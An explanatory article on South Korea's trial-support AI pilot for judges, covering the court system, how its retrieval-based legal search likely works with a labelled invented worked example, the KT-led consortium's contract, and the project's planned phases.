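# South Korea's trial-support AI system for judges

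## What did South Korea's courts open in February 2026, and why?

South Korea's trial-support AI system is a legal research tool for the country's judges and court staff. The Supreme Court of Korea announced on 13 February 2026 that it had opened the system as a pilot. When a user types in a question, the system returns a summary of the main points with the supporting statutes and precedents (earlier court decisions that serve as authority in later cases). It runs on the judiciary's internal network and does not depend on a commercial service such as ChatGPT.

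The court has published little about the system, so most of the detail comes from the press. Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, reported on the day of the announcement that the system bases its answers on Supreme Court precedents, lower-court judgments, statutes, the Supreme Court's own rules, official interpretations, practice manuals and annotated commentaries. The Korea Times, in *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, reported that the judgments cover every ruling since 2013. According to Choi, the system is supposed to identify the legal issues in a question and look for material that fits the question's intent and context, whereas an ordinary keyword search only matches words.

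The system is for judges and court staff. The courts also plan a separate search service that would let the public find judgments by asking in everyday language. The business daily Edaily (이데일리) reported the plan on 9 June 2026 in *법원, AI 활용 '지능형 판결문검색 시스템' 구축 추진*.

During the pilot, judges can already use the system in their work while the court is still correcting it. According to Choi, the Supreme Court warned that some answers may be inaccurate or incomplete and left the final review to the user. It plans to collect comments from the courts and use them to improve the accuracy of the answers and how the system presents supporting evidence. Choi's report gives no end date for the pilot and no level of accuracy the system must reach before it ends. 이데일리 still called it a pilot on 28 September 2026, in *법원공무원, AI에 밀려날까…'감축 아닌 재배치' 제안* (2026).

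The first phase of the system, which opened in February, does legal research using the law and past decisions. For example, a judge can ask it what the Supreme Court has held on a point of law. It does not read the case record, meaning the complaints, answers and briefs that the parties file, so it can't tell a judge what the defendant argued in a brief. The Korea Times reported that the courts want a second phase to summarise those documents and pick out the issues in them, with development starting perhaps as early as 2026. It also reported that they want later phases to check draft rulings for logical errors and awkward phrasing.

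### The courts and their administration

The system has to serve all three levels of South Korea's courts. The lowest level has 18 district courts, with 42 branch courts and 99 municipal courts under them, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Courts*. High courts in six cities hear appeals, and the Supreme Court, with a Chief Justice and 13 other justices, hears final appeals. South Korea also has specialised courts for family, administrative, bankruptcy and intellectual property cases.

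A single district judge hears most smaller cases, and appeals from that judge go to a three-judge appellate panel within the district court. Three district judges together hear civil claims above 500 million won (about US$330,000) and more serious criminal cases, and appeals from them go to a high court. Both routes end at the Supreme Court. Since 12 March 2026, a party has also been able to challenge a court judgment before the separate Constitutional Court for infringing constitutional rights, as Verfassungsblog's *Bringing the Courts to the Constitution* (2026) describes.

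The National Court Administration, the administrative body under the Supreme Court, runs the AI project. It manages the judiciary's staff, budget, buildings and statistics, and English-language newspapers sometimes call it the Court Administration Office. Its head is called the Minister but is not a member of the government. The Minister is a Supreme Court justice who works under the direction of the Chief Justice and, according to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Introduction*, does not hear cases while in the post.

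The National Court Administration's future is uncertain. On 2 December 2025 the ruling Democratic Party unveiled a reform plan that included abolishing it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party Unveils Final Judicial Administration Reform Plan*. The idea came back in August 2026. 서울신문's *대법관 ‘서면 제청’ 논란에 與 ‘법원행정처 폐지론’ 다시 수면 위로* (2026) covers lawmaker Kim Seung-won's proposal to replace the administration with an office that only carries out decisions, and to set up a judicial administration committee. Either change would presumably mean that another body had to take over the AI project.

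### What a precedent is worth

South Korean law starts from statutes, and precedents settle what the statutes leave open, but their formal force is narrow. Article 8 of the *Court Organization Act*, in an older English version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), makes a higher court's ruling binding on the court below only "with respect to the case in question". If the Supreme Court sends a dispute back, the lower court must follow what it decided, but Article 8 does not require a judge to follow that ruling in a similar dispute between other parties.

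In practice, a Supreme Court precedent carries much more weight than that. The Supreme Court of Korea describes its opinions as the most authoritative precedents for interpreting the law, and because it also hears the final appeal, a judge who departs from them clearly risks being reversed. Most appeals go to a panel of four justices, who must agree unanimously. If the justices think an earlier interpretation needs to be modified, the case goes to the full bench, where at least two-thirds of all the justices must take part and a majority decides.

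This makes legal research harder than finding a decision with similar facts. The judge needs the Supreme Court's current reading of the statute, and needs to know whether the full bench has since replaced it. A district court judgment can still be useful, for instance as a guide to how another judge set damages or a sentence, but it carries less authority. A tool that returned both kinds of decision without distinguishing them would still leave much of the work to the judge. One judge asked in 2024 for a search that could retrieve recent precedents, full-bench rulings and suitable civil precedents on command, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The First Step in Creating an AI Ecosystem within the Court*.

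### How judges searched before

The courts had been computerising for decades by then. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Digitalization Progress* traces the effort to a feasibility study that the court requested in 1979. A first system for civil cases followed in 1986. In 1995 a computer network reached 28 of the country's 166 courts, and by 2004 every court was on it. In 2007 the judiciary completed JUSTICE, short for Judge's Unified System for Intelligent Case Management, which judges use to manage trial schedules, follow the progress of cases and draft judgments. The court's English pages also call JUSTICE a "trial support system", so it is easy to confuse with the 2026 system, but it is case-management software that dates from long before today's language models.

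Electronic litigation, in which parties file documents online and the court handles the case digitally, developed alongside these tools. Since 2025 the judiciary has been introducing a new generation of its case management system. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Case Management System* describes it as an attempt to digitalise court procedure fully, from filing to oral hearings. Digitalisation matters more for the second phase than for the first, because software can only summarise briefs that are in digital form.

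Judges could look up the law in the Comprehensive Legal Information System, a search site also open to the public. It holds the country's statutes and legal literature. According to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Public Services*, it also has roughly 80,000 precedents from the Supreme Court, 60,000 decisions from the courts below it and 5,000 from the Constitutional Court. Precedents link to the legislation they apply. A legal thesaurus and autocomplete help users who do not know the exact term.

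These features help, but the searcher still has to guess which words a useful judgment will contain and then read through the results. A judge with a lease deposit dispute who searches for "lease" and "deposit" will find decisions that use both words, whatever legal question they decided. The public search site also holds only 60,000 selected decisions from the district and high courts, a small part of what those courts have produced. The judiciary keeps judgments from all cases nationwide in a separate internal store, the Judgment Management System. If The Korea Times is right that the new tool covers every ruling since 2013, the tool must draw on something much closer to that store than to the public site, though the court has not said so explicitly.

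### Three terms

The 2026 system adds a language model to the search. A language model is an AI model that has learned from a large body of text and produces text by predicting what comes next. On its own, it can write a fluent paragraph on lease deposits without looking up any statute.

This is also how a language model produces hallucinations. *판사 81% “AI가 만든 ‘가짜 판례’ 경험”* (김, 2026) describes a hallucination as something untrue that AI presents as if it were the right answer. Courts worry most about false precedents, which are cited decisions that do not exist or do not say what the person citing them claims.

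Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual countermeasure to hallucination. Software first searches a collection of documents, and the language model then answers from the passages found, which the user can open and check. *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim, defines it as a technique for minimising hallucination and basing answers on accurate internal data. The note is about a separate legal assistant that the government opened to civil servants in July 2026. Errors are still possible because the search can bring up the wrong passages and the model can misreport the right ones.

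Choi's account of the trial-support AI system fits this pattern, since the system searches for related materials, summarises them and shows the precedents and statutes underneath. Choi does not use the term "retrieval-augmented generation", so the conclusion that the system uses it is an inference from how the system behaves.

### Delay, and the missing figures

Officials and politicians say AI is needed in the courts to reduce delay. When Cheon Dae-yeop took over the National Court Administration in January 2024, he called for plans to use AI in trials and stressed the need for creative ways to deal with slow trials, The Asia Business Daily reported. Kim Dong-ah, a Democratic Party lawmaker, attacked the project's spending in October 2026 but agreed with using AI to relieve trial delay, according to 최 (2026), in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*.

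The February announcement was more modest. As Choi reported it, the system should help judges and staff find and review legal materials more quickly. Whether faster research shortens lawsuits depends on how much of their length is spent on research. A case can also spend months waiting for a hearing date, an expert's opinion or a party the court cannot locate.

Few figures are available, but The Korea Times, reporting on the government's case for a larger bench, said each Supreme Court justice handles an average of 3,478 cases a year, or about 14 per working day. Such a load is possible partly because, outside criminal cases, the court may dismiss an appeal without giving reasons if its grounds fall outside the categories set by law. The remedy already under way doesn't involve AI. From March 2028, the court will gain four justices a year for three years, bringing the total to 26. If the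 number of appeals stayed the same, that alone would nearly halve the average.

But the 3,478 figure is for the top court. District and high court judges conduct the trials, and neither Choi, The Korea Times nor 최 gives a caseload for them or an average time from filing to judgment. Press coverage of the project therefore provides no baseline for later measuring whether the system made trials faster.

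Judges' comments in 2024 explain why the courts began with research. A high court judge, quoted in an article that the legal newspaper Law Times supplied to The Asia Business Daily, said that reviewing similar precedents is one of the most time-consuming parts of drafting a judgment, and that better search could help make up for a shortage of judicial researchers, the staff who do legal research for judges. The AI Research Association, a group inside the courts, asked its member judges where AI was most urgently needed, and 29 answered. Nineteen chose the supply of similar judgments, 17 chose search systems and 16 chose the summarising of briefs. Fewer chose the drafting of judgments, with 12 selecting it for civil and family cases and 11 for criminal cases. Because the respondents all belonged to an AI group, the results cannot be generalised to all judges. Still, the project has followed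 their order of priorities fairly closely, with search in the first phase and summaries of briefs in the second.

Some of the larger hopes for the system depend on that second phase. Chung Tae-ho, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that AI will quickly review case records, identify the key issues and find the relevant precedents and statutes. The system that opened in February does not yet read case records. Chung added that the results will depend on how systematically the judiciary has collected and organised its rulings.

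### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- January 2024: Cheon Dae-yeop called for plans to use AI in trials on becoming head of the National Court Administration.
- First half of 2024: The National Court Administration held its first AI lecture for judges and staff, with 108 people in the room and about 40 online.
- October 2024: Officials prepared a plan for an AI platform for an internal meeting; it was public by April 2025, as Yoo (2025) reported in *AI platform for judges planned in South Korea, marking endorsement for AI*.
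- July 2025: The National Court Administration signed a four-year contract with a private consortium, according to 최.
- 13 February 2026: The Supreme Court announced the opening of the pilot.
- March 2026: Distribution began of a guidebook for judges on the safe use of commercial AI tools, the subject of The Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*.
- April 2026: The National Court Administration signed the contract for the project's second year.
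- 9 June 2026: The National Court Administration announced the separate AI judgment search for the public.
- June 2026: The National Court Administration was considering fines, among other measures, against the citing of nonexistent precedents, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026).
- 12 October 2026: Kim Dong-ah disclosed that the National Court Administration had spent none of the project's 2026 budget by September.
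- 2 November 2026: The Supreme Court published a survey in which eight in ten judges had met AI-generated false precedents in their cases, the subject of The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Judges complained of irrelevant results from the trial-support AI system in 이데일리's *"엉뚱한 판례만 주르륵"…판사가 외면하는 '재판지원 AI'* (2026).

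## How does a question become an answer with precedents and statutes?

When a judge asks a question, the system identifies the legal issue, searches, summarises and attaches its sources. Choi's report on the February 2026 announcement gives no more detail than this, and the other press coverage does not explain the search method either. The account below therefore describes how such systems usually work, and the Korean one may differ in its details.

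### What the system draws on

Besides Supreme Court precedents, lower-court judgments and statutes, the collection that Choi describes contains:

- The Supreme Court's own rules, which are mostly about procedure.
- Various decisions and authoritative interpretations. Choi does not name the bodies behind them, but an authoritative interpretation is usually a government agency's official reading of a law that it applies.
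- Practice manuals, which guide judges and court staff through a type of proceeding.
- Annotated commentaries, which go through a statute article by article and collect the case law and scholarship on each.

These sources differ widely in authority. A manual may give the clearest explanation of a point and still be wrong because the Supreme Court has since changed its interpretation. A good answer has to show whether each statement is based on a full-bench ruling or a manual.

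The Korea Times reported that the system has every ruling from 2013 onward. The collection almost certainly includes older Supreme Court precedents too, since judges still rely on many of them, so 2013 is probably the year from which its ordinary judgments are complete.

No source identifies the database that supplies the documents. It may be the search site that judges already use. The Court Library's *Comprehensive Legal Information* describes how the library collects and processes precedents and legal documents for that site, which also includes material from the Constitutional Court, the National Assembly and the Ministry of Government Legislation. This is a guess, based on how much cleaning and labelling the developers would save by reusing the site's data. The size of the pilot's collection is also unclear. 최 reported that the project plan covers 7,243,781 documents, but that figure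 includes complaints and briefs, which the pilot does not read.

### Preparing the documents

The system probably works by retrieval-augmented generation, a term that officials elsewhere in the South Korean state use openly. According to Shin & Kim, the government's legal assistant for civil servants took only about a month to build, partly because the government's shared AI platform already had retrieval-augmented generation set up for statutes.

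Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words each. A judgment can run to dozens of pages and decide several issues, and a search that treated it as one block would mix those issues together. Each passage keeps a label with the case number, court and date, so the software can trace it back to the full document.

Splitting a judgment into passages at the wrong point can misrepresent the law. A Supreme Court judgment often sets out the lower court's reasoning before accepting or rejecting it. If the split separates the reasoning from the rejection, the collection will contain a passage that reads like a statement of the law but contradicts the Supreme Court's decision. Overlapping the passages and splitting at the judgment's own headings both reduce this risk. Published Supreme Court precedents are easier to handle because they usually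 come with an official summary of the holding, which most lower-court judgments lack.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A passage about a landlord who won't repay a deposit should get a similar list to one about a lessor who is withholding security money, even though the two share hardly any words. A person usually can't say what any one number stands for. The software stores each vector with its passage in an index.

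### Searching and writing the answer

When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The software then looks for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, each with n numbers, the formula is:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²))

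The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles, which the software treats as unrelated.

Vector search is weak where exact wording matters. Passages on two neighbouring articles of a statute can have almost identical vectors, and a case number has very little meaning for a vector to capture. Most systems therefore also run a keyword search, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. Korean needs some extra processing because particles attach to nouns, so the software has to find 보증금 (deposit) inside 보증금을 and 보증금이.

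Singapore's LawNet, a legal research platform for lawyers, is a comparable service. Kwek (2026), in *Speech by the Honourable Justice Kwek Mean Luck at TechLaw.Fest 2026*, described a single search bar that takes both keywords and ordinary questions, and a question-and-answer function that relies on LawNet's own legal content. It is unknown whether the Korean pilot also combines keyword and question searches. Konan Technology, a member of the KT consortium building the Korean platform, brings search and labelling technology to the project, according to Chang (2025), in *KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction*.

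The software merges the results of the two searches into a shortlist of perhaps fifty or a hundred passages. Another model then re-ranks the shortlist by processing the question together with each passage and scoring how well the passage answers it. This is more accurate than comparing vectors computed separately for each, but much slower, so systems do it only for the shortlist.

Finally, the software gives a language model the question, the best few passages, and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The software usually also instructs the model to mark which passage supports each sentence. It then turns those marks into links that take the judge to the full judgment or statute.

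### A worked example

This example uses invented judgments, an invented change in the case law and invented vectors of three numbers each. A judge hearing a tenant's claim for an unreturned deposit asks: "The landlord sold the flat during the lease, and the lease has now ended. Who has to return the deposit?"

The collection holds three candidates:

- **Judgment A** (Supreme Court, full bench, 2019). The buyer alone must return the deposit, provided that the tenant had moved in and registered the address before the sale.
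- **Judgment B** (Supreme Court, four-justice panel, 1998). The tenant may claim the deposit from either the seller or the buyer. The full bench abandoned this view in Judgment A.
- **Judgment C** (district court, criminal case, 2023). A landlord committed fraud by taking deposits from dozens of tenants and then selling the flats.

In this toy version, the three numbers measure how much a text deals with returning a deposit, a change of owner, and crime. The question's vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Judgment A's vector is (4, 3, 0), which also has length 5. The top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24 and the bottom is 5×5 = 25, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

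Suppose the keyword search ranks Judgment C first, because the court repeated "landlord" and "deposit" for every victim, and Judgment A last, because the justices wrote "lessor" and "transferee" instead. One common way to merge the two lists is to score each judgment as 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and add the two scores.

| Judgment | Vector | Cosine similarity | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Merged score |
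|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| B | (8, 15, 0) | 84/85 = 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| C | (2, 1, 2) | 10/15 = 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |

The vector search ranks Judgment B highest even though it has been overruled. Both Supreme Court decisions deal with exactly the judge's question, and cosine similarity measures what a text is about, not whether it is still good law. After merging, the order is B, C, A. A system that passed only the top two judgments to the language model would leave out A, which states the current law.

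Re-ranking can repair some of this. Judgment C should drop to the bottom, because it decides whether a landlord committed a crime and not who owes the money. Judgments A and B would stay close together, since each gives a direct answer. To choose between them, the software needs a record of which decisions the full bench has overruled. With such a label in the index, it can move Judgment A to the top and keep Judgment B only as history. The judge might then see this:

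> The buyer has to return the deposit, as long as the tenant had moved in and registered the address before the sale (Judgment A, Supreme Court, full bench, 2019). An earlier decision also allowed a claim against the seller (Judgment B), but the full bench has overruled it. The relevant statute is the Housing Lease Protection Act (link to the article on the sale of a rented home).

The judge can open Judgment A and check the proviso. The judge still has to check the parties' documents to see whether this tenant registered the address in time.

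### What can go wrong at each step

**The search misses the governing case.** This can happen because the text was split in the wrong place, the wording was unusual, or the case ranked just below the cut-off, as Judgment A nearly did. In very large collections, the software often saves time by comparing the question with only part of the index, so it can skip the best match. This is probably the hardest error for a judge to notice, because the answer reads well, its citations are real, and nothing on the screen shows that a case is missing.

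**The search returns a superseded case.** If the index had no label for overruled decisions, the example would have produced a confident answer from Judgment B. Amended statutes are harder to catch. If a 2015 judgment correctly applied an article that parliament rewrote in 2020, the label would miss it because no court overruled the judgment. In November 2026 an interviewee told 이데일리 that a legal AI service needs a network for real-time data exchange to keep up with amended statutes and new precedents. For a tool on an internal court network, that presumably means a steady feed of new material from outside.

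**The summary misstates a real case.** The language model receives Judgment A and writes that the buyer must return the deposit, but leaves out the condition about moving in and registering. Judgment A is the right case, but the answer is wrong for a tenant who never registered. To catch this kind of error, LawNet's developers built a tool when they added AI summaries of Singapore judgments. It highlights the parts of an AI response that appear to deviate significantly from the source, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New AI service to help lawyers go through 15000 judgments*. Law clerks who knew the cases also reviewed close to 350 of the AI's results.

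**The citation does not support the sentence.** Suppose the model adds that the buyer also owes interest from the day after the lease ended, and cites Judgment A. The link works and the judgment is about deposits and buyers, but the court did not discuss interest. The claim may be correct law, but the judge can't tell from the cited judgment, and a hurried reader may take the link as proof.

Retrieval does a lot to prevent invented citations. Without it, a language model produces a case number the same way it produces any other text. South Korean case numbers follow a regular pattern of a year, a code for the type of case and a serial number, so a false one looks just like a real one. With retrieval, the software can copy the number from the label on the passage. It can also check every case number in the answer against the retrieved passages and block any that don't match. A program can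 do this reliably because it only has to compare strings.

The other errors have no such simple test. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires understanding both the summary and the judgment, and the software can't find a missing case by searching the list of cases it retrieved. Retrieval also doesn't completely prevent false citations. If the system doesn't check case numbers, the model can still make one up based on its training. It can also cite a case mentioned in a retrieved passage and describe it without having its text.

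Small error rates add up across steps. If finding the right case, confirming that it is current, summarising it and attaching the right citation each succeeded 95% of the time, and failures were independent, all four would succeed in about 81% of answers (0.95⁴). The 95% rate is hypothetical, not measured in the pilot, but it shows how each part of a system can do well in testing while judges still get bad answers fairly often.

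### Does the pilot use generative AI?

Choi wrote in February 2026 that the system uses generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text. In June, a Korea Herald article carried by The Straits Times described the pilot and added that the judiciary "is also pushing to introduce generative AI into the system", which suggests the system did not yet use it. The two reports contradict each other unless they mean different things by generative AI.

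Choi's description of the answers does not make clear whether a language model writes the summaries in new sentences or software copies the most relevant sentences from a judgment. A judge who saw a few lines of text above a list of precedents might not know which method produced them.

The courts' earlier plans suggest that the system generates answers. The Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'* described a plan for a system that answers questions in natural language, much like the generative AI services already on the market. The courts had also worked separately on search. The Asia Business Daily's *2024 LegalTech AI Special Show Unveils Legal Blueprint* reported that the National Court Administration's director of judicial informatisation presented a model that year that recommends judgments similar to the case at hand but does not write answers.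 MLex's *South Korea judiciary to build AI platform to help judges* (2025) described a platform with multiple models and applications, which the courts would build in stages over four years. Search and text generation could therefore have arrived at different times.

Some users apparently don't think of the pilot as generative AI. In November 2026, 이데일리 quoted one person who compared it unfavourably with generative AI and likened it to a search engine on the level of the web portals Naver or Google. This complaint about quality is weak evidence of how the software works.

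Choi's report deserves more weight than the June article because it appeared on the day of the announcement and followed it closely, while the June article has only one sentence on the point and no detail. Most likely, the pilot already generates short summaries, and the June sentence refers to a wider use of generative AI in later phases. But much of the evidence would also fit a pilot that mostly retrieves and excerpts sources. Such a system would misstate cases less often than one that writes summaries, because it would show the court's own words, but it could just as easily miss the governing case or return a superseded one.

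### Training data or a collection to search?

Choi also wrote that the AI uses the precedents, statutes and manuals as "training data". In the strict sense, training means adjusting a model's internal numbers by running text through it. A trained model may reproduce parts of the documents, but it has no copy to look things up in, unlike a search index, which keeps the documents themselves.

The system must have a searchable collection, because it shows the underlying precedents and statutes next to its answers. The Straits Times article fits this better than Choi's phrase does, since it describes the pilot as "loaded with" precedents, judgments, manuals and commentaries. Korean officials and reporters also seem to use words like "learn" loosely. In 2024, a prosecution official presented a tool that recommends documents from similar investigations. The Asia Business Daily reported that the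 tool was trained on about 270,000 documents and would automatically learn new ones as cases came in. Since the tool recommends existing documents, "learn" may mean little more than adding new ones to its index.

The system certainly searches the documents, and it may well be trained on them too, in the strict sense of training. According to 최, the project plan has the contractor process documents so that AI can both search them and learn from them. Chang reported that KT will build an AI model specialised in law, and the obvious way to do that is to train a general model further on legal text. No source states which documents, if any, were used to train the model behind the pilot.

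When the law changes, the courts can add a new full-bench ruling to an index within minutes and label the old one as overruled. But a model that has learned the old rule from thousands of judgments keeps it until it is retrained, and may apply it even when the passage it is given states the new rule.

### Mi:dm 2.0

The language model most likely to be involved is Mi:dm 2.0, which KT developed itself. Chang's article and the Asia Business Daily's *KT Embarks on 14.5 Billion KRW "Supreme Court AI Platform" Project* both reported that KT's bid offered several language models for legal work, with Mi:dm 2.0 as a basis. The model is hard to recognize in English-language coverage of the contract because its Korean name, a play on the word for faith or trust, was translated as "Trust:um 2.0" in the first article and "Mi:um 2.0" in the second.

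KT's technical report, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), describes two versions of the model, both of which work in Korean and English. The Base version has 11.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and the Mini version has 2.3 billion. KT built Base by training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch and then adding layers. Both versions are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, change and use them, including commercially.

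These models are small by current standards, which is convenient for a court that wants to run everything on its own machines. At two bytes per parameter, the Base version takes up about 23 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. Both versions can handle 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the instructions, question, retrieved passages and answer must all fit within that limit. Twenty passages of 600 tokens would take up 12,000 and leave plenty of room, but several long judgments in full might not fit.

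KT put much of its effort into Korean text. Its engineers designed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, around the structure of Korean words so that the same sentence takes up fewer tokens. They filtered Korean web pages in eight stages and added synthetic text where good Korean text was scarce, partly by translating English material. Synthetic text makes up about 14% of the training data. KT lists legal texts among the public documents in the corpus, but the category that covers academic papers, books, government documents and dictionaries accounts for only 0.71% of the data. The result is a general Korean model trained on some legal text, which is presumably why KT offered the court a specialised legal version.

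KT reports top-tier results on KMMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from Korean exams in many subjects, when the model answers without seeing worked examples. It also reports strong results in its own evaluations on language, the humanities and social science. Neither set of results measures legal research, and a model that can choose the right option out of four can still omit the proviso from Judgment A when it writes a summary.

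No source confirms that the pilot runs on Mi:dm 2.0. Chang and the Asia Business Daily described what KT had offered and planned to build, but they wrote in July 2025, about seven months before the pilot opened. Choi reported that the system does not rely on public AI services or commercial language models. That would fit a copy of Mi:dm 2.0 on the court's own servers, but it would fit another openly licensed model equally well. KT's bid included several models, and different ones may handle search and summaries. The courts could change the model later without rebuilding the collection, because the language model that writes the answers is separate from the index that supplies the passages.

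## Who is building the system, what does it cost, and what comes next?

Four companies led by KT, one of South Korea's big telecoms operators, are building the trial-support AI system for 14.49955 billion won (about US$9.6 million). KT and the Supreme Court signed the contract in July 2025, and the work should take 45 months. The research tool that opened in February 2026 is the first part of the system and the only part judges are known to have access to so far.

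### From plan to contract

In spring 2025 the National Court Administration's informatisation division released a strategy plan for the project. South Korean public bodies usually draw up such a plan before inviting bids for a large IT system, to settle what it should do and roughly what it will cost. The project had a budget of 16 billion won and was due to be completed in 2028, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'*. Under the plan, besides doing legal research, the system would read new complaints and indictments, write reports on the legal issues in a case and transcribe hearings.

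On 28 April 2025 the National Court Administration announced a committee to advise it on AI, as the Asia Business Daily's *AI Technology to Be Used in Judicial Proceedings* reported. Its chair is Lee Sukyeon, a Supreme Court justice who is also a joint professor of computing at KAIST, a science and technology university. The other members include the head of LG's AI research lab, the director of the AI Safety Research Institute, and professors of engineering and law. The committee is to review the project and its roadmap, and to act as a verification body during development, but Choi's report on the opening of the pilot does not mention any review by the committee.

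The National Court Administration scheduled a 30 April briefing for companies and academics. KT announced on 21 July that it had signed the contract.

The courts have agreed to pay the KT consortium 14.5 billion won, but the figure in the plan was 16 billion, and no source explains the difference. The 16 billion was most likely an estimate and the 14.5 billion the price after bidding, since bidders often offer less than the budget. Some of the 16 billion may also have been for costs outside the main contract, such as independent inspection of the work. Either explanation could easily account for the gap of about 9%.

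That sum is committed one year at a time. 최 describes the deal as a long-term continuing contract (장기계속계약). In South Korean public procurement, this means that the two sides agree on the whole job and its total price at the start, but sign a separate contract for each year's work within that year's budget. The National Court Administration signed the second yearly contract in April 2026. If parliament cut the project's budget, the later years' work would presumably be reduced or delayed.

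### What each company does

KT designs and builds the whole platform. According to Chang, this includes a language model specialised in law, the search service, tools for extracting and summarising issues, and support for drafting judgments.

KT gave more technical detail in March 2026, when it announced that it would show the project at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair. Financial News' *AI Goes to the Supreme Court and Schools* (2026) reported that the search service combines a vector database with retrieval-augmented generation, confirming what Choi's description had suggested. KT said it would supply Mi:dm 2.0 and two models called Llama K, a name that suggests a link to Meta's openly available Llama models. KT did not specify in the announcement which of the three models the pilot uses.

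KT also said it had trained its own models on 20 billion "pieces" of legal data. It probably meant tokens, because 20 billion is implausibly high for a count of documents.

Some of KT's legal work is public. *LegalMidm* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean legal model that KT and Korea University built on Mi:dm 2.0. According to the project page, *KT-Korea University Collaborative Research*, this research directly helped KT win the Supreme Court contract. But the team chose the model's six tasks by looking at what 20 legal technology companies sell, and two of the six, drafting complaints and drafting petitions, are jobs for a party's lawyer. A judge needs a model that can compare the complaint with the answer and identify where they conflict, which takes different training examples.

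LBox already sells AI services to the legal profession. Jang and colleagues list it among the companies whose products answer questions about the law or a given document, summarise, and draft. Chang reported that LBox brings experience of running such a service commercially, which neither KT nor the courts had in the same form.

Konan Technology contributes search and data labelling, which means attaching information to documents so that software can use it, such as marking the passage of a judgment that states the holding. The company was founded in 1999 and had sales of about 34 billion won in 2025, according to its annual report for that year. Public bodies accounted for 81% of its new orders in 2025 by value. It also has its own language model, though there are no reports that the court will use it.

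In June 2026 Konan announced another legal contract, worth 6.55 billion won, to build an AI search of statutes and case law for the Ministry of Government Legislation. *Konan Technology Wins Ministry of Government Legislation's 'Generative AI Legal Search' Project* (Kim, 2026) listed the Supreme Court system among the projects the company had successfully carried out. This overstated the system's progress, since only one of its four phases was in pilot.

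The ministry's contract does allow a rough price comparison, though. It runs for 550 days and averages about 360 million won a month, against about 320 million for the court's. The two jobs are quite different, but the court does not seem to be paying an unusual rate.

Chang and the Asia Business Daily both name MTData as a consortium member, but neither describes its role or says how the four companies divide the money.

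KT has a commercial interest in promoting the project. It told the Asia Business Daily that it wants to use the court contract to win more AI business from government and companies. Much of the detail about the platform comes from KT's publicity, so judges may not be able to use every function KT lists.

### What exists and what is still to come

Financial News reported that the project has four phases and must meet 128 requirements in 12 areas, but it did not list the requirements or date the phases. The second-year contract followed the first by nine months. If the first phase lasted those nine months and the other three last a year each, the project will take 45 months. Each phase would end in spring, and the last would finish around April 2029, slightly later than the strategy plan intended.

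The table shows the status of each function. No press report reproduces the contract, so "contracted" means that KT or the project plan lists the function as part of the work.

| Function | What it should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Answer a question with a summary, precedents and statutes | Delivered as a pilot, February 2026 |
| Summaries and issue analysis | Summarise complaints, answers and briefs, and pick out what the parties dispute | Contracted; issue analysis due 2027–2028 |
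| Review of new cases | Pull the claims or charges out of a new filing and produce a checklist | Contracted; due 2027–2028 |
| Drafting help | Assist with judgments and review reports | Contracted; no date |
| Checks of draft rulings | Catch logical errors, formal mistakes and awkward phrasing | Planned for a later phase |
| Speech to text | Show subtitles in court and produce transcripts | Contracted; no date |
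| Address search | Find a person's address and contact details in the case record | Contracted; planned for a later phase |
| Removal of personal information | Find and mask personal details in documents | Contracted; no date |
| Settlement proposals | Estimate the chance of a settlement and suggest terms | Optional in the 2025 plan; no sign of it in KT's list |

The dates in the second and third rows come from News1's *법사위 소관기관 중 대법원만 AI 시스템 활용…보안 구축은 '아직'* (2026), which reported in October that the more advanced functions would follow one after another in 2027 and 2028. The Korea Times said the second phase would start in 2026, which is consistent with those dates if work began under the April 2026 contract and judges get the results a year or two later.

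KT's March announcement is harder to reconcile with this because it describes the search service as already supporting speech to text and the review of new cases. Given News1's later report, that description most likely refers to the finished platform.

When reviewing a new civil complaint, the software would extract the claims and put them in a fixed structure. For an indictment, the strategy plan also calls for it to list the penal provisions in force at the time of the alleged act and any further orders that could accompany a sentence. A criminal court generally has to apply the law as it stood when the defendant acted, so a system that matched the charge to today's statute could show the judge the wrong maximum sentence.

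The strategy plan includes a service whose name appears in English as "Roclock", almost certainly a romanisation of the Korean loanword for "law clerk". The software would analyse the case record, identify the legal issues, gather material on each and write a review report, which is roughly what a judicial researcher does for a judge. It is the most ambitious function in the plan and depends on most of the others. If the issue analysis misses a defence that the tenant raised on page 40 of a brief, the report will probably omit it too, however good the legal research is.

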